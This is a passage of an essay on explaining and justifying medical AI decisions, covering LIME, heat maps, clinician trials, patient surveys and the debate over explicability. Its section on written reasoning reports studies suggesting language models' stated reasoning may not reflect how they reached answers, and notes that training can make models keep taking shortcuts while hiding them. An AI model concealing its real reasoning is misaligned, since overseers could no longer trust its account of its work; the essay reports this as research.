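Muralidharan and colleagues go further and suggest that doctors may withhold how the model reached its answer. They accept that withholding relevant information from a patient can be paternalistic, but argue that withholding irrelevant and upsetting information is not. They think it would be irrational to reject good advice because a machine reached it for bad reasons. People do not, for example, stop condemning slavery when they learn that others condemn it on grounds they find objectionable.

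That comparison suits someone whose own reasons are enough to settle the question. A patient who relies partly on the model's reliability has more reason to care about badminton, because it suggests that the model may go wrong for people like him. Muralidharan and colleagues mention that the researchers who labelled the training data might have overvalued the ability to play sport. If so, the hospital needs to know, whatever it tells Hal. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) propose judging tools by their justifiability when nobody can explain them, but accept that explanations also help with audits, error analysis and legal accountability. Schaefer is a co-author of both papers.

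### Reasons that persuade too well

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe justifying a decision as giving reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person receiving it. But people accept bad reasons too. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism, but say this would not be a reason to offer them.

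Language models are good at producing acceptable reasons for either side, as GPT-4's letters about growth hormone showed. The language model in a Justifiable AI would have to defend whatever the black box recommends, so if the black box is wrong, the patient would receive an argument for the wrong treatment. Bob may notice a false statement or a gap in the logic, but he is less likely to notice an omission.

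The sample argument for Hal shows how easily this could happen. Besides a list of the side effects, it includes the claim that few people would tolerate them for another six months of life. This could make a patient who wants those months feel unreasonable. The claim may also be false, since many of the women whom Jansen and colleagues questioned during chemotherapy would have accepted the treatment for very little benefit. Those women were not dying, but their answers give little reason to think that most patients refuse chemotherapy when the gain is small.

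Alice resists the argument because she has one definite goal and can see at once that the argument doesn't address it. A patient with no settled view about comfort and survival would find it much harder to say what was missing. Muralidharan and colleagues want the language model to offer several arguments where it can, but all of them would support the same treatment. A fairer system would also offer arguments for chemotherapy. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar suggestion for doctors, who might think harder if software gave them several recommendations or explanations.

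### Whether Bob needs the help

A good doctor already does much of what a Justifiable AI would do. Bob thinks chemotherapy suits Alice better, and he could explain why in a couple of sentences about the birth and the side effects. Babic and colleagues argue that people should generally do this themselves, because facts about patients and treatments can't settle which values should come first. They doubt that machines are good at choosing between competing values and reject the idea that a machine could settle moral questions by finding out what most people believe.

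This is in tension with Justifiable AI, and Savulescu co-wrote both papers. The tension is limited, since Bob and Alice would still judge the language model's arguments and make the decision. But it matters whether Bob or the model drafts the arguments, because the draft determines which considerations he and Alice discuss first.

A drafted argument would be most useful when the doctor and the black-box model disagree. If Bob had favoured palliative care from the start, he could have explained his own reasons to Alice. Because he favoured chemotherapy, he has no reasons of his own for the model's advice and can only guess at what he has missed. A list of possible reasons might remind him of a side effect or an interaction with another illness.

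It might also save time, though the patient would not necessarily benefit. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) reviews 45 papers. Some writers hope that AI will give doctors more time to talk to their patients. Others expect health systems to use the time to see more patients, in which case Bob might hand Alice the printed argument and move on to the next patient.

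### Justifying the model to the public

Alice might also want to know why the hospital uses a model that maximises QALYs in the first place. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, set out what an organisation would have to publish for people to debate that. For Bob's hospital, it would come to four things:

- the model's goal, and why the hospital thinks it worth pursuing
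- how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, including whose quality weights they used
- how well the model performed, and on which patients they tested it
- evidence that the hospital applies the same model in the same way to everyone.

This is a justification addressed to society. Loi and colleagues ask people to judge the system from an impartial standpoint. They argue that if its design is justified and the organisation applies it consistently, the resulting decisions are justified too, including those based on predictions that turn out to be wrong. They imagine someone who accepts all this and asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" They answer that an exception for one person would be unfair to the rest. In their example, a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, but staff give it to the head physician's son without a draw.

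That is a good answer for anyone waiting for a liver but a poor one for Alice, because her chemotherapy doesn't take treatment away from another patient unless the budget is very tight. She can accept that the model is reasonable for the hospital to use and still decide that her own aim is different.

Publishing the goal would still help her, because she would learn that the model counts the month of the birth the same as any other month and could ask Bob to allow for that. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know the rationale behind it as well as how the system works. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues add that a tool cannot be justified to patients if other people set its criteria without them. They want patients involved at the design stage, when their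 views can still change what the tool maximises.

### A list of options

Much of Alice's difficulty would disappear if the black box predicted what each treatment would do and left out the recommendation. With invented figures, Bob's screen might show:

| | Palliative care | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical survival | 4 months | 7 months |
| Chance of being alive in six months | 20% | 60% |
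| Likely effects | Tiredness, with pain mostly under control | Tiredness, nausea, mouth sores, loss of appetite |

Alice could see that chemotherapy triples her chance of being there for the birth, and that it might still fail. She would not need to know how the model arrived at 60%, as long as Bob had good reason to trust the figure. The model could be as opaque as the one that recommended palliative care and still be more useful to her, because she could apply her own values to its output.

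Muralidharan and colleagues give two replies to the proposal that AI be used only to establish the medical facts. The first is that systems such as Watson for Oncology already rank treatments and more will follow. That is a reason to set standards for such systems, but it does not show that hospitals should prefer them. The second is that predictions may also need justification, because somebody ought to understand why they meet the relevant standards. This is right, since a figure of 60% depends on which attributes and training examples were chosen. But Bob and his colleagues can check much of this on behalf of all their patients, while only Alice can say how much the birth matters to her.

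A list has drawbacks too. Accurate figures for both treatments would be hard to get, because patients who choose chemotherapy tend to be fitter than those who do not, which could lead a model to overestimate the drugs' benefit. Some patients would find the figures overwhelming or would rather not see them. Babic and colleagues discuss a Stanford University model that predicts whether a patient will die within the next 3 to 12 months, and ask whether respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy is a reason to tell her the result. Explaining how the model works would not answer that question.

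Bob would therefore still have to find out what Alice wanted to know and help her understand it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a patient needs to be told plainly what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes her options, and she should be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's recommendation. Bob could give Alice the 60% figure, say how far he trusted it, and recommend chemotherapy as his own advice. If the birth turned out to be due in eight months instead of six, he could use the model to estimate her chance of living that long, and she could reconsider.

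## What explanations do for clinicians and patients: the experiments

The argument about Alice depends on post-hoc explanations being accurate, and Hatherley and colleagues thought doctors could learn even from approximate ones. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly on diagnosis and rarely on treatment choice. Others have asked patients what they want explained.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. A faithful explanation is not always useful, because a doctor can misread it.

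### How LIME imitates a black box

LIME never looks inside the model. It works in four steps:

1. It invents many patients who differ slightly from the real one.
2. It runs each of them through the black box and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to the invented patients who are most like the real one.
4. It fits a simple equation to the results. The size of each term shows how much that attribute mattered.

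Suppose a black box predicts the risk that Alice would die within six months if she had chemotherapy, and that she has lost 6 kg. For patients otherwise like her, the model puts the risk at 20% if they have lost up to 5 kg. The risk then climbs steadily to 60% at 7 kg and stays there. The table compares the black box with two equations. The narrow one comes from invented patients who have lost between 5 and 7 kg, and the wide one from five who have lost 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kg. (For simplicity, all the invented patients count equally.)

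| Weight lost | Black box | Narrow equation | Wide equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 20% | −40% | 16% |
| 4 kg | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| 6 kg (Alice) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 kg | 60% | 80% | 52% |
| 10 kg | 60% | 120% | 64% |

Both equations give the right risk for Alice. But Bob would learn from the narrow one that each extra kilogram adds 20 points to her risk, and from the wide one that it adds 6. The narrow equation describes the model accurately for patients very similar to Alice but gives impossible risks for less similar ones. The wide one is roughly right for everybody but misses how steeply Alice's risk rises with weight. Somebody has to choose how far the invented patients may differ from Alice, and Bob would probably never hear about that choice.

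LIME can also generate impossible patients, such as a woman who has lost 10 kg while her body mass index has stayed the same. The black box still produces an output for her, which influences the equation. Even a perfectly faithful equation describes the model, not the disease. Alice might conclude that regaining weight would help her live to see the birth, when her weight loss may only be a sign of how far the cancer has advanced.

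### What a heat map marks

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite a survey in which a method called Grad-CAM was one of the two most common ways of explaining AI in that field. A neural network that reads images contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern and records where on a coarse grid the pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the prediction would rise if each filter responded more strongly, and uses that figure as the filter's weight. Then, for each square of the grid:

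heat = (weight of filter 1 × its response there) + (weight of filter 2 × its response there) + …

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and colours the squares with the highest totals.

A model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might have one filter that responds to cloudy patches in the lung, with a weight of 1, and another that responds to thin bone, with a weight of 3. In a square over the lung, the responses are 2 and 0, so the heat is (1 × 2) + (3 × 0) = 2. In a square over the spine, they are 0 and 2, so the heat is (1 × 0) + (3 × 2) = 6. The heat map is brighter over the spine, which accurately shows the model's error of using bone to diagnose a lung infection.

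A heat map shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. If the lung had lit up instead, the cause might have been an infection, an old scar or a tube, and the map would have looked the same in each case. A map that highlights a sensible place is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* gives a similar warning about explanations in general, that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. According to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists also differ on what matters most.

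Explanations have been more clearly useful to people who check models before or after clinicians use them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of hospital records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The association was real, but the predictions could have gone wrong if the hospital had changed how it arranged religious visits. A doctor looking at one explanation for one patient is much less likely to find a fault like that than somebody with time to study the whole model.

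### Whether written reasoning produced the answer

A language model can explain its advice in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to follow than an equation or a coloured X-ray. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an explanation's faithfulness depends on how explicitly it controls the prediction. Suppose a language model lists a patient's abnormal test results, and a short formula calculates her risk from that list alone. The list must then be what produced the risk estimate. If the model instead gives its advice and adds reasons afterward, nothing ensures that those reasons match what led to the advice.

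Experts cannot tell from reading a model's explanation whether it describes how the model reached its answer. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* compares the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with that of medical experts. Close agreement would show that the model's written reasoning is medically sound, but the model could still have reached its answer in some other way.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran an indirect test by taking 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam set and replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning each time. In one question the correct option had been "Reassurance". The patient's condition was the same in both versions,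 so a model that had used reasoning to choose reassurance should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, and the weakest, Llama 3.3, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

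These results suggest that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers, even though their written reasoning was supposed to be based on the patient's details. But the altered questions may also be harder for anyone, because choosing "none" means ruling out every other option. No doctors took the test for comparison. Bedi and colleagues ran it in March and April 2025, and since the two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, today's models would probably lose less than those tested.

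A more direct test would be to change one fact in the case, see whether the answer changed, and check whether the written reasoning mentioned that fact. The studies of patients' values came close to this when they found models that acknowledged a patient's wishes but barely changed their advice. Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

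### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Many people hope that explanations will help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their test results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

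Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see heat maps. The predictions came from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

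| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

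The maps failed even though they correctly highlighted the features the model used, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. The University of Michigan version of the article shows a patient without pneumonia whose map highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the shoulder may assume the map is blurry, especially if she doesn't know that a model can work out a patient's age from an X-ray.

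### Do newer trials agree?

The main results for heat maps are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

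Yesil (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, where visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions. He adds that ignoring correct advice did more harm than trusting wrong advice. Annotations may work better than heat maps if they mark something the clinician can see and judge for herself.

Written explanations have done better in one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. A control group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage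 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists to spot mistakes, but their own figures give that only partial support:

| GPT-4's advice | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |
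| Radiologists who followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |

Radiologists followed mistaken advice much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no less often than with the plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, nearly all of them accepted it even if the reasoning was faulty. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for this. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though that also removed the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

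GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. A radiologist who accepted everything it wrote would have caught none of its errors and still scored higher than her colleagues on average. So a trial can show that an explanation improves accuracy without showing that it improves oversight. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy.

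Xu and colleagues tested both correct and incorrect AI advice with 153 primary care doctors, who named skin conditions from photographs. The share of cases in which the doctors' first answer was right rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw a prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. The difference between these gains could be due to chance. The written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

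Wrong predictions reduced the doctors' accuracy only slightly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But without AI, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen much. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more, which supports the researchers' view. However, the comparison measures reliance by how many people were never right when the AI was wrong, and that would include a student who ignored the AI and made her own mistake.

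The timing of the AI's advice also matters. When doctors saw the AI's answer and written explanation before forming a view, the share who never correctly disagreed with it rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore want clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the doctor had a hypothesis and had little effect afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it helps or harms.

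Few of these experiments involved choosing a treatment. In one that did, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a suggested dose, and with a suggested dose and an explanation. Their accuracy improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A panel of experts supplied the correct doses, which no panel could have done for Alice.

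Clinicians may want practical guidance rather than an account of the model. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical details and performance figures, while the clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output in their usual work.

### When people without medical training read the explanation

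Xu and colleagues also recruited 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by a language model. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

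| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. People seem to have treated the explanation as a reason to agree rather than using it to check the prediction. In one case the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and its written explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. That was a plausible reading of an unusual mole, and a person with no training could not have seen that it was wrong. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article on the published version of the study, adds that the written explanations often made people more confident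 in wrong answers.

Whether the written explanation was worth having depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with a bare prediction, it added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the text raises average accuracy when:

4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*), or *a* > 58%

The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so the text improved average accuracy even though it made people more likely to accept the AI's errors. But average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless trip to the doctor as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

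The study's set-up partly resembles the Justifiable AI proposed for Alice, because a language model wrote reasons for another model's answer. But Alice would judge only the values in the argument and leave the medical facts to Bob, whereas these participants had to judge medical facts without a doctor's help. The study used GPT-4V, which is now old, to write the reasons, and the researchers accept that their instructions may have made it sound too confident.

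### What the public says it wants

Surveys seem to disagree about whether patients care more about accuracy or explanation. Much of the disagreement comes from the choices researchers offered patients.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who heard expert witnesses and discussed the subject for five days. The jurors then chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert and gave a full explanation. System B matched the expert and gave a partial one. System C was more accurate than the expert and gave none.

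| Use | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Most jurors preferred the unexplained system in the stroke case (86%) and the kidney case (92%), but they wanted explanations in the other two. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. That comparison fits a patient who has received an organ, but Sarah Meredith, who was still waiting for a liver, very much wanted to know the allocation rules.

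In both medical examples, the jurors could take the goal for granted, since everyone wants the right diagnosis and a kidney that works. If they had learned that system C favoured some patients by counting survival over only five years, they might have asked for more explanation. The jurors also had to accept that the most accurate system would give no explanation. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and real systems may not force such a sharp trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

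The Danish survey found the opposite. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary AI systems that differed in six features. They used these choices to estimate how desirable each version of a feature was. A feature's weight depends on the gap in desirability between its best and worst versions.

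| Feature | Best version | Worst version | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician decides (1.90) | System decides (−1.90) | 3.80 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a physician's (1.11) | None (−0.84) | 1.94 | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | System tested for it (0.60) | Not tested (−0.60) | 1.20 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Much better than a physician (0.27) | As good as a physician (−0.32) | 0.59 | 6.6% |

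(The other two features, the type of decision and the severity of the disease, together had a weight of 4.5%.)

Explanation appears to matter four times as much as performance in this survey, where every system performed at least as well as a physician. Respondents therefore never had to give up safety to get an explanation. If the survey had included a system much worse than a physician, and respondents had rated it at −2.0, the gap for performance would have grown to 2.27, larger than the gap for explanation, even if their views on explanation had stayed the same. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including it would probably have changed the weights, but they did not expect hospitals to use such a system, so they left it out.

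Most of the value that the Danish respondents placed on explanation came from raising its quality from worse than a physician's to as good as a physician's. That improvement was worth 1.38, while moving from no explanation to one worse than a physician's was worth 0.57. Physicians explain their advice by talking about the illness and the treatment, not about how their brains work, so many respondents may have been asking for something closer to a justification than to a LIME equation.

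Other surveys show the same effect of framing. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study of dermatology patients in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants first read that more accurate systems are often less explainable, and they put accuracy first when they had to trade one against the other.

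The Danes most wanted a physician to be responsible, a wish that also appears in newer research. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than health professionals assumed, as long as a human oversaw it. The Michigan experiment suggests that a human overseer may catch fewer errors than those patients expect.

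### Satisfaction, understanding and better decisions

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. Under the points system, for example, Bob could tell Alice that the model would have recommended chemotherapy if she had not lost weight. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of clinical scenarios with physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients). Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

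An experiment on reviewing medical images supports the same conclusion. Counterfactual explanations produced higher scores for understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or a third method among 118 participants who were not medical experts. People may like counterfactuals because they are short and concern their own case. But greater trust is only an improvement if the model is trustworthy, and a satisfied patient may still draw the wrong conclusion; Alice, for example, could take the sentence about her weight as advice to eat more.

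These studies measured four different things, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others:

| What researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Stated preference: which system people say they want | van der Veer and colleagues, Ploug and colleagues |
| Satisfaction: how much people like an explanation | *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, the experiment with 118 non-experts |
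| Understanding: whether people grasp how the model behaves | The experiment with 118 non-experts |
| Better decisions: whether people are right more often | Jabbour and colleagues, Spitzer and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |

In the last row, a better decision meant a correct diagnosis. For a patient choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care, it would mean a choice that fitted her values, and none of these studies measured that. A trial could record patients' priorities first and then give them a recommendation without an explanation, a LIME equation, a written justification or a list of predicted results. Some of the recommendations would have to be wrong for the patient, because if all the advice were right, any explanation that made people agree more often would look helpful.

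## Should explicability be a requirement?

The experiments provide little evidence that explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. Many ethicists still want to require explicability for medical AI, and they mean more by it than a heat map or a paragraph on a screen. Their opponents would require only proof that the model works.

### What the proposal demands

In *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a committee of 12 experts chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared six published sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted under autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The exception was a demand, made under several names, that people should understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. The committee called this explicability and divided it into two questions: "how does it work?" and "who is responsible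 for the way it works?"

Floridi and his co-authors think explicability makes the other four principles achievable. People have to understand what a model does before they can tell whether it does good or harm. Before they hand it a decision, they need to know how it would act in their place. If it treats someone unfairly, they need to know roughly why before they can hold anyone responsible. The committee also recommended that people be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted explicability in its ethics guidelines.

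A model can be intelligible without anyone being accountable for it, or the reverse. The 2009 kidney equation fits on one line, yet nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the delays it caused. A hospital could also accept full liability for a model that none of its staff understand.

The question of how a model works also covers several demands. Adams mentions a scheme by Frank Ursin and colleagues with four levels: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Writers use these words in different ways, but a hospital whose black box reads chest scans might apply them like this:

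| Level | What someone could ask for | Can the hospital provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A notice that software read the scan | Yes |
| Intelligibility | A plain account of what the software looks for and whose scans it learned from | Mostly |
| Interpretability | A way to follow the path from this scan to this result | No |
| Explainability | The reasons for this result | Only an approximate post-hoc explanation |

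The hospital could call its software explicable because of the first two rows, and a critic could disagree because of the third. A law or guideline that only required AI to be explicable would not settle which of them was right.

### A principle, or a means to the other four?

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger accept that medical AI should be explicable but argue that this doesn't require a fifth principle. As Adams describes their argument, doctors and developers already have to prevent harm, which requires systems that people can oversee. Respect for autonomy already requires an honest conversation in which patients come to understand their situation, and justice requires a fair chance to appeal. Cortese and colleagues add that if explicability matters only because it serves other principles, it is a condition for meeting them and not a principle itself.

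Adams replies that the four principles were originally meant as a middle level between moral theories, which people dispute, and rules for treating patients, not as the deepest truths of ethics. They qualified as principles because followers of different theories could accept them. He thinks explicability qualifies in the same way, since any plausible theory would condemn a professional who used tools she knew she could not understand.

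The dispute would matter most for an opaque model that did better than its rivals on all four older principles. If explicability had independent weight, the model's opacity would still count against it. But Adams ranks explicability below the other four, so he and his critics would probably reach the same verdict. The practical disagreement is about whether an opaque model can do that well.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the principle of explicability should apply to individual decisions, not to AI systems as such. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing, because the need for an explanation depends on what someone did and whom it harmed. He argues that the same goes for AI, so people should decide which decisions need explaining, whoever or whatever makes them.

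Robbins gives the example of software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He would judge it by those figures alone. He also claims that it cannot cause harm, because any case it missed would have gone unnoticed without it. That claim is too strong, because operators who rely on the software may stop listening for the signs themselves. Robbins partly concedes this in a footnote.

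He also sees a problem with asking for explanations of decisions that do need them. To check a model's reasons, someone must already know which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knows that could write an ordinary program to apply them, and would not need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. For instance, a law school might agree to admit students on grades and test scores, and use a model to find the best combination. A reviewer can also spot a forbidden consideration, such as a patient's religion, without a complete list of the permitted ones.

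### The case for tested accuracy

Early designers of medical AI wanted a system to justify its advice from what doctors know about causes and from the principles of the field. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes that ideal and argues against making it a requirement. Medicine often lacks the causal knowledge, and in those cases he thinks putting explanation ahead of accuracy would harm patients, because a less accurate model misses more diseases and sends more people for needless tests.

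Babic and colleagues point out that researchers still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a similar view, that "informed consent has never required a mechanistic understanding of an intervention", only an understanding of its risks and benefits.

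Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a stricter version, which *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out. They hold that doctors are justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a reliable process. Reliability here covers how people built, tested and maintained the model, and whether its output is a sensible guide to the decision. Software that scored faces for criminality would fail this test even if it did well on a set of photographs, because experts know that face shape is not evidence of crime.

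The main difficulty for all these arguments is that a model can pass an accuracy test for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. Adams discusses a well-known model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die and learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died with that care and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicted 5% would match the records, but a doctor who relied on it to send such patients home would deny them the care that kept the risk at 5%.

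London's supporters could answer that models, like drugs, should have to pass trials in real patients. A trial in which doctors used the pneumonia model would probably expose the error, but some patients might die first. Somebody who could read the model would see the error at once. A trial might also miss a similar error about a rare condition. So there is a good safety case for making models understandable to the people who build and check them, even if patients and busy clinicians never see an explanation.

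Another problem, Buijsman notes, is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. He describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

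These results weaken the argument from accuracy, though neither study was about medicine. They give less support to explanations. Buijsman accepts that the usual methods of explanation seldom improve people's decisions, and suggests this is because they do not give people real understanding. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, since he could say the same of any explanation that failed. He has better evidence from a few studies in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when researchers designed the explanations to make answers easier to check. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions overall, its results give no reason to reject it.

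### Are doctors held to a lower standard?

Doctors often cannot say exactly why they reached a judgement, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their actions are often not the real causes. Adams explains why this is a problem for his own position. Ordinary doctors violate explicability every day if it applies to everyone, but applying it only to AI looks like a double standard.

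Adams answers that other people can explain a doctor's judgement even when she cannot. If a surgeon feels that a patient is too frail for an operation but can't say why, a colleague can point to what surgeons learn to look for. AI developers make choices too, but he argues that a model's output does not reliably follow from professional norms as a doctor's judgement does.

That answer is better at explaining what surgeons usually do than what one surgeon did on a particular day, when she may have been tired or prejudiced. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists who classify data can be influenced by irrelevant features without knowing it, and that it can still be rational for others to trust their classifications. If trusting people does not require knowing what influenced their judgment, defenders of explicability need another reason to demand more of machines.

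Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. The researchers in Edinburgh could run the liver formula on the same simulated patient with and without cancer, which nobody can do with a surgeon. But a surgeon can take part in an argument. If a colleague asks whether she would say the same of a fitter patient of the same age, she may change her mind or have to justify judging the two patients differently.

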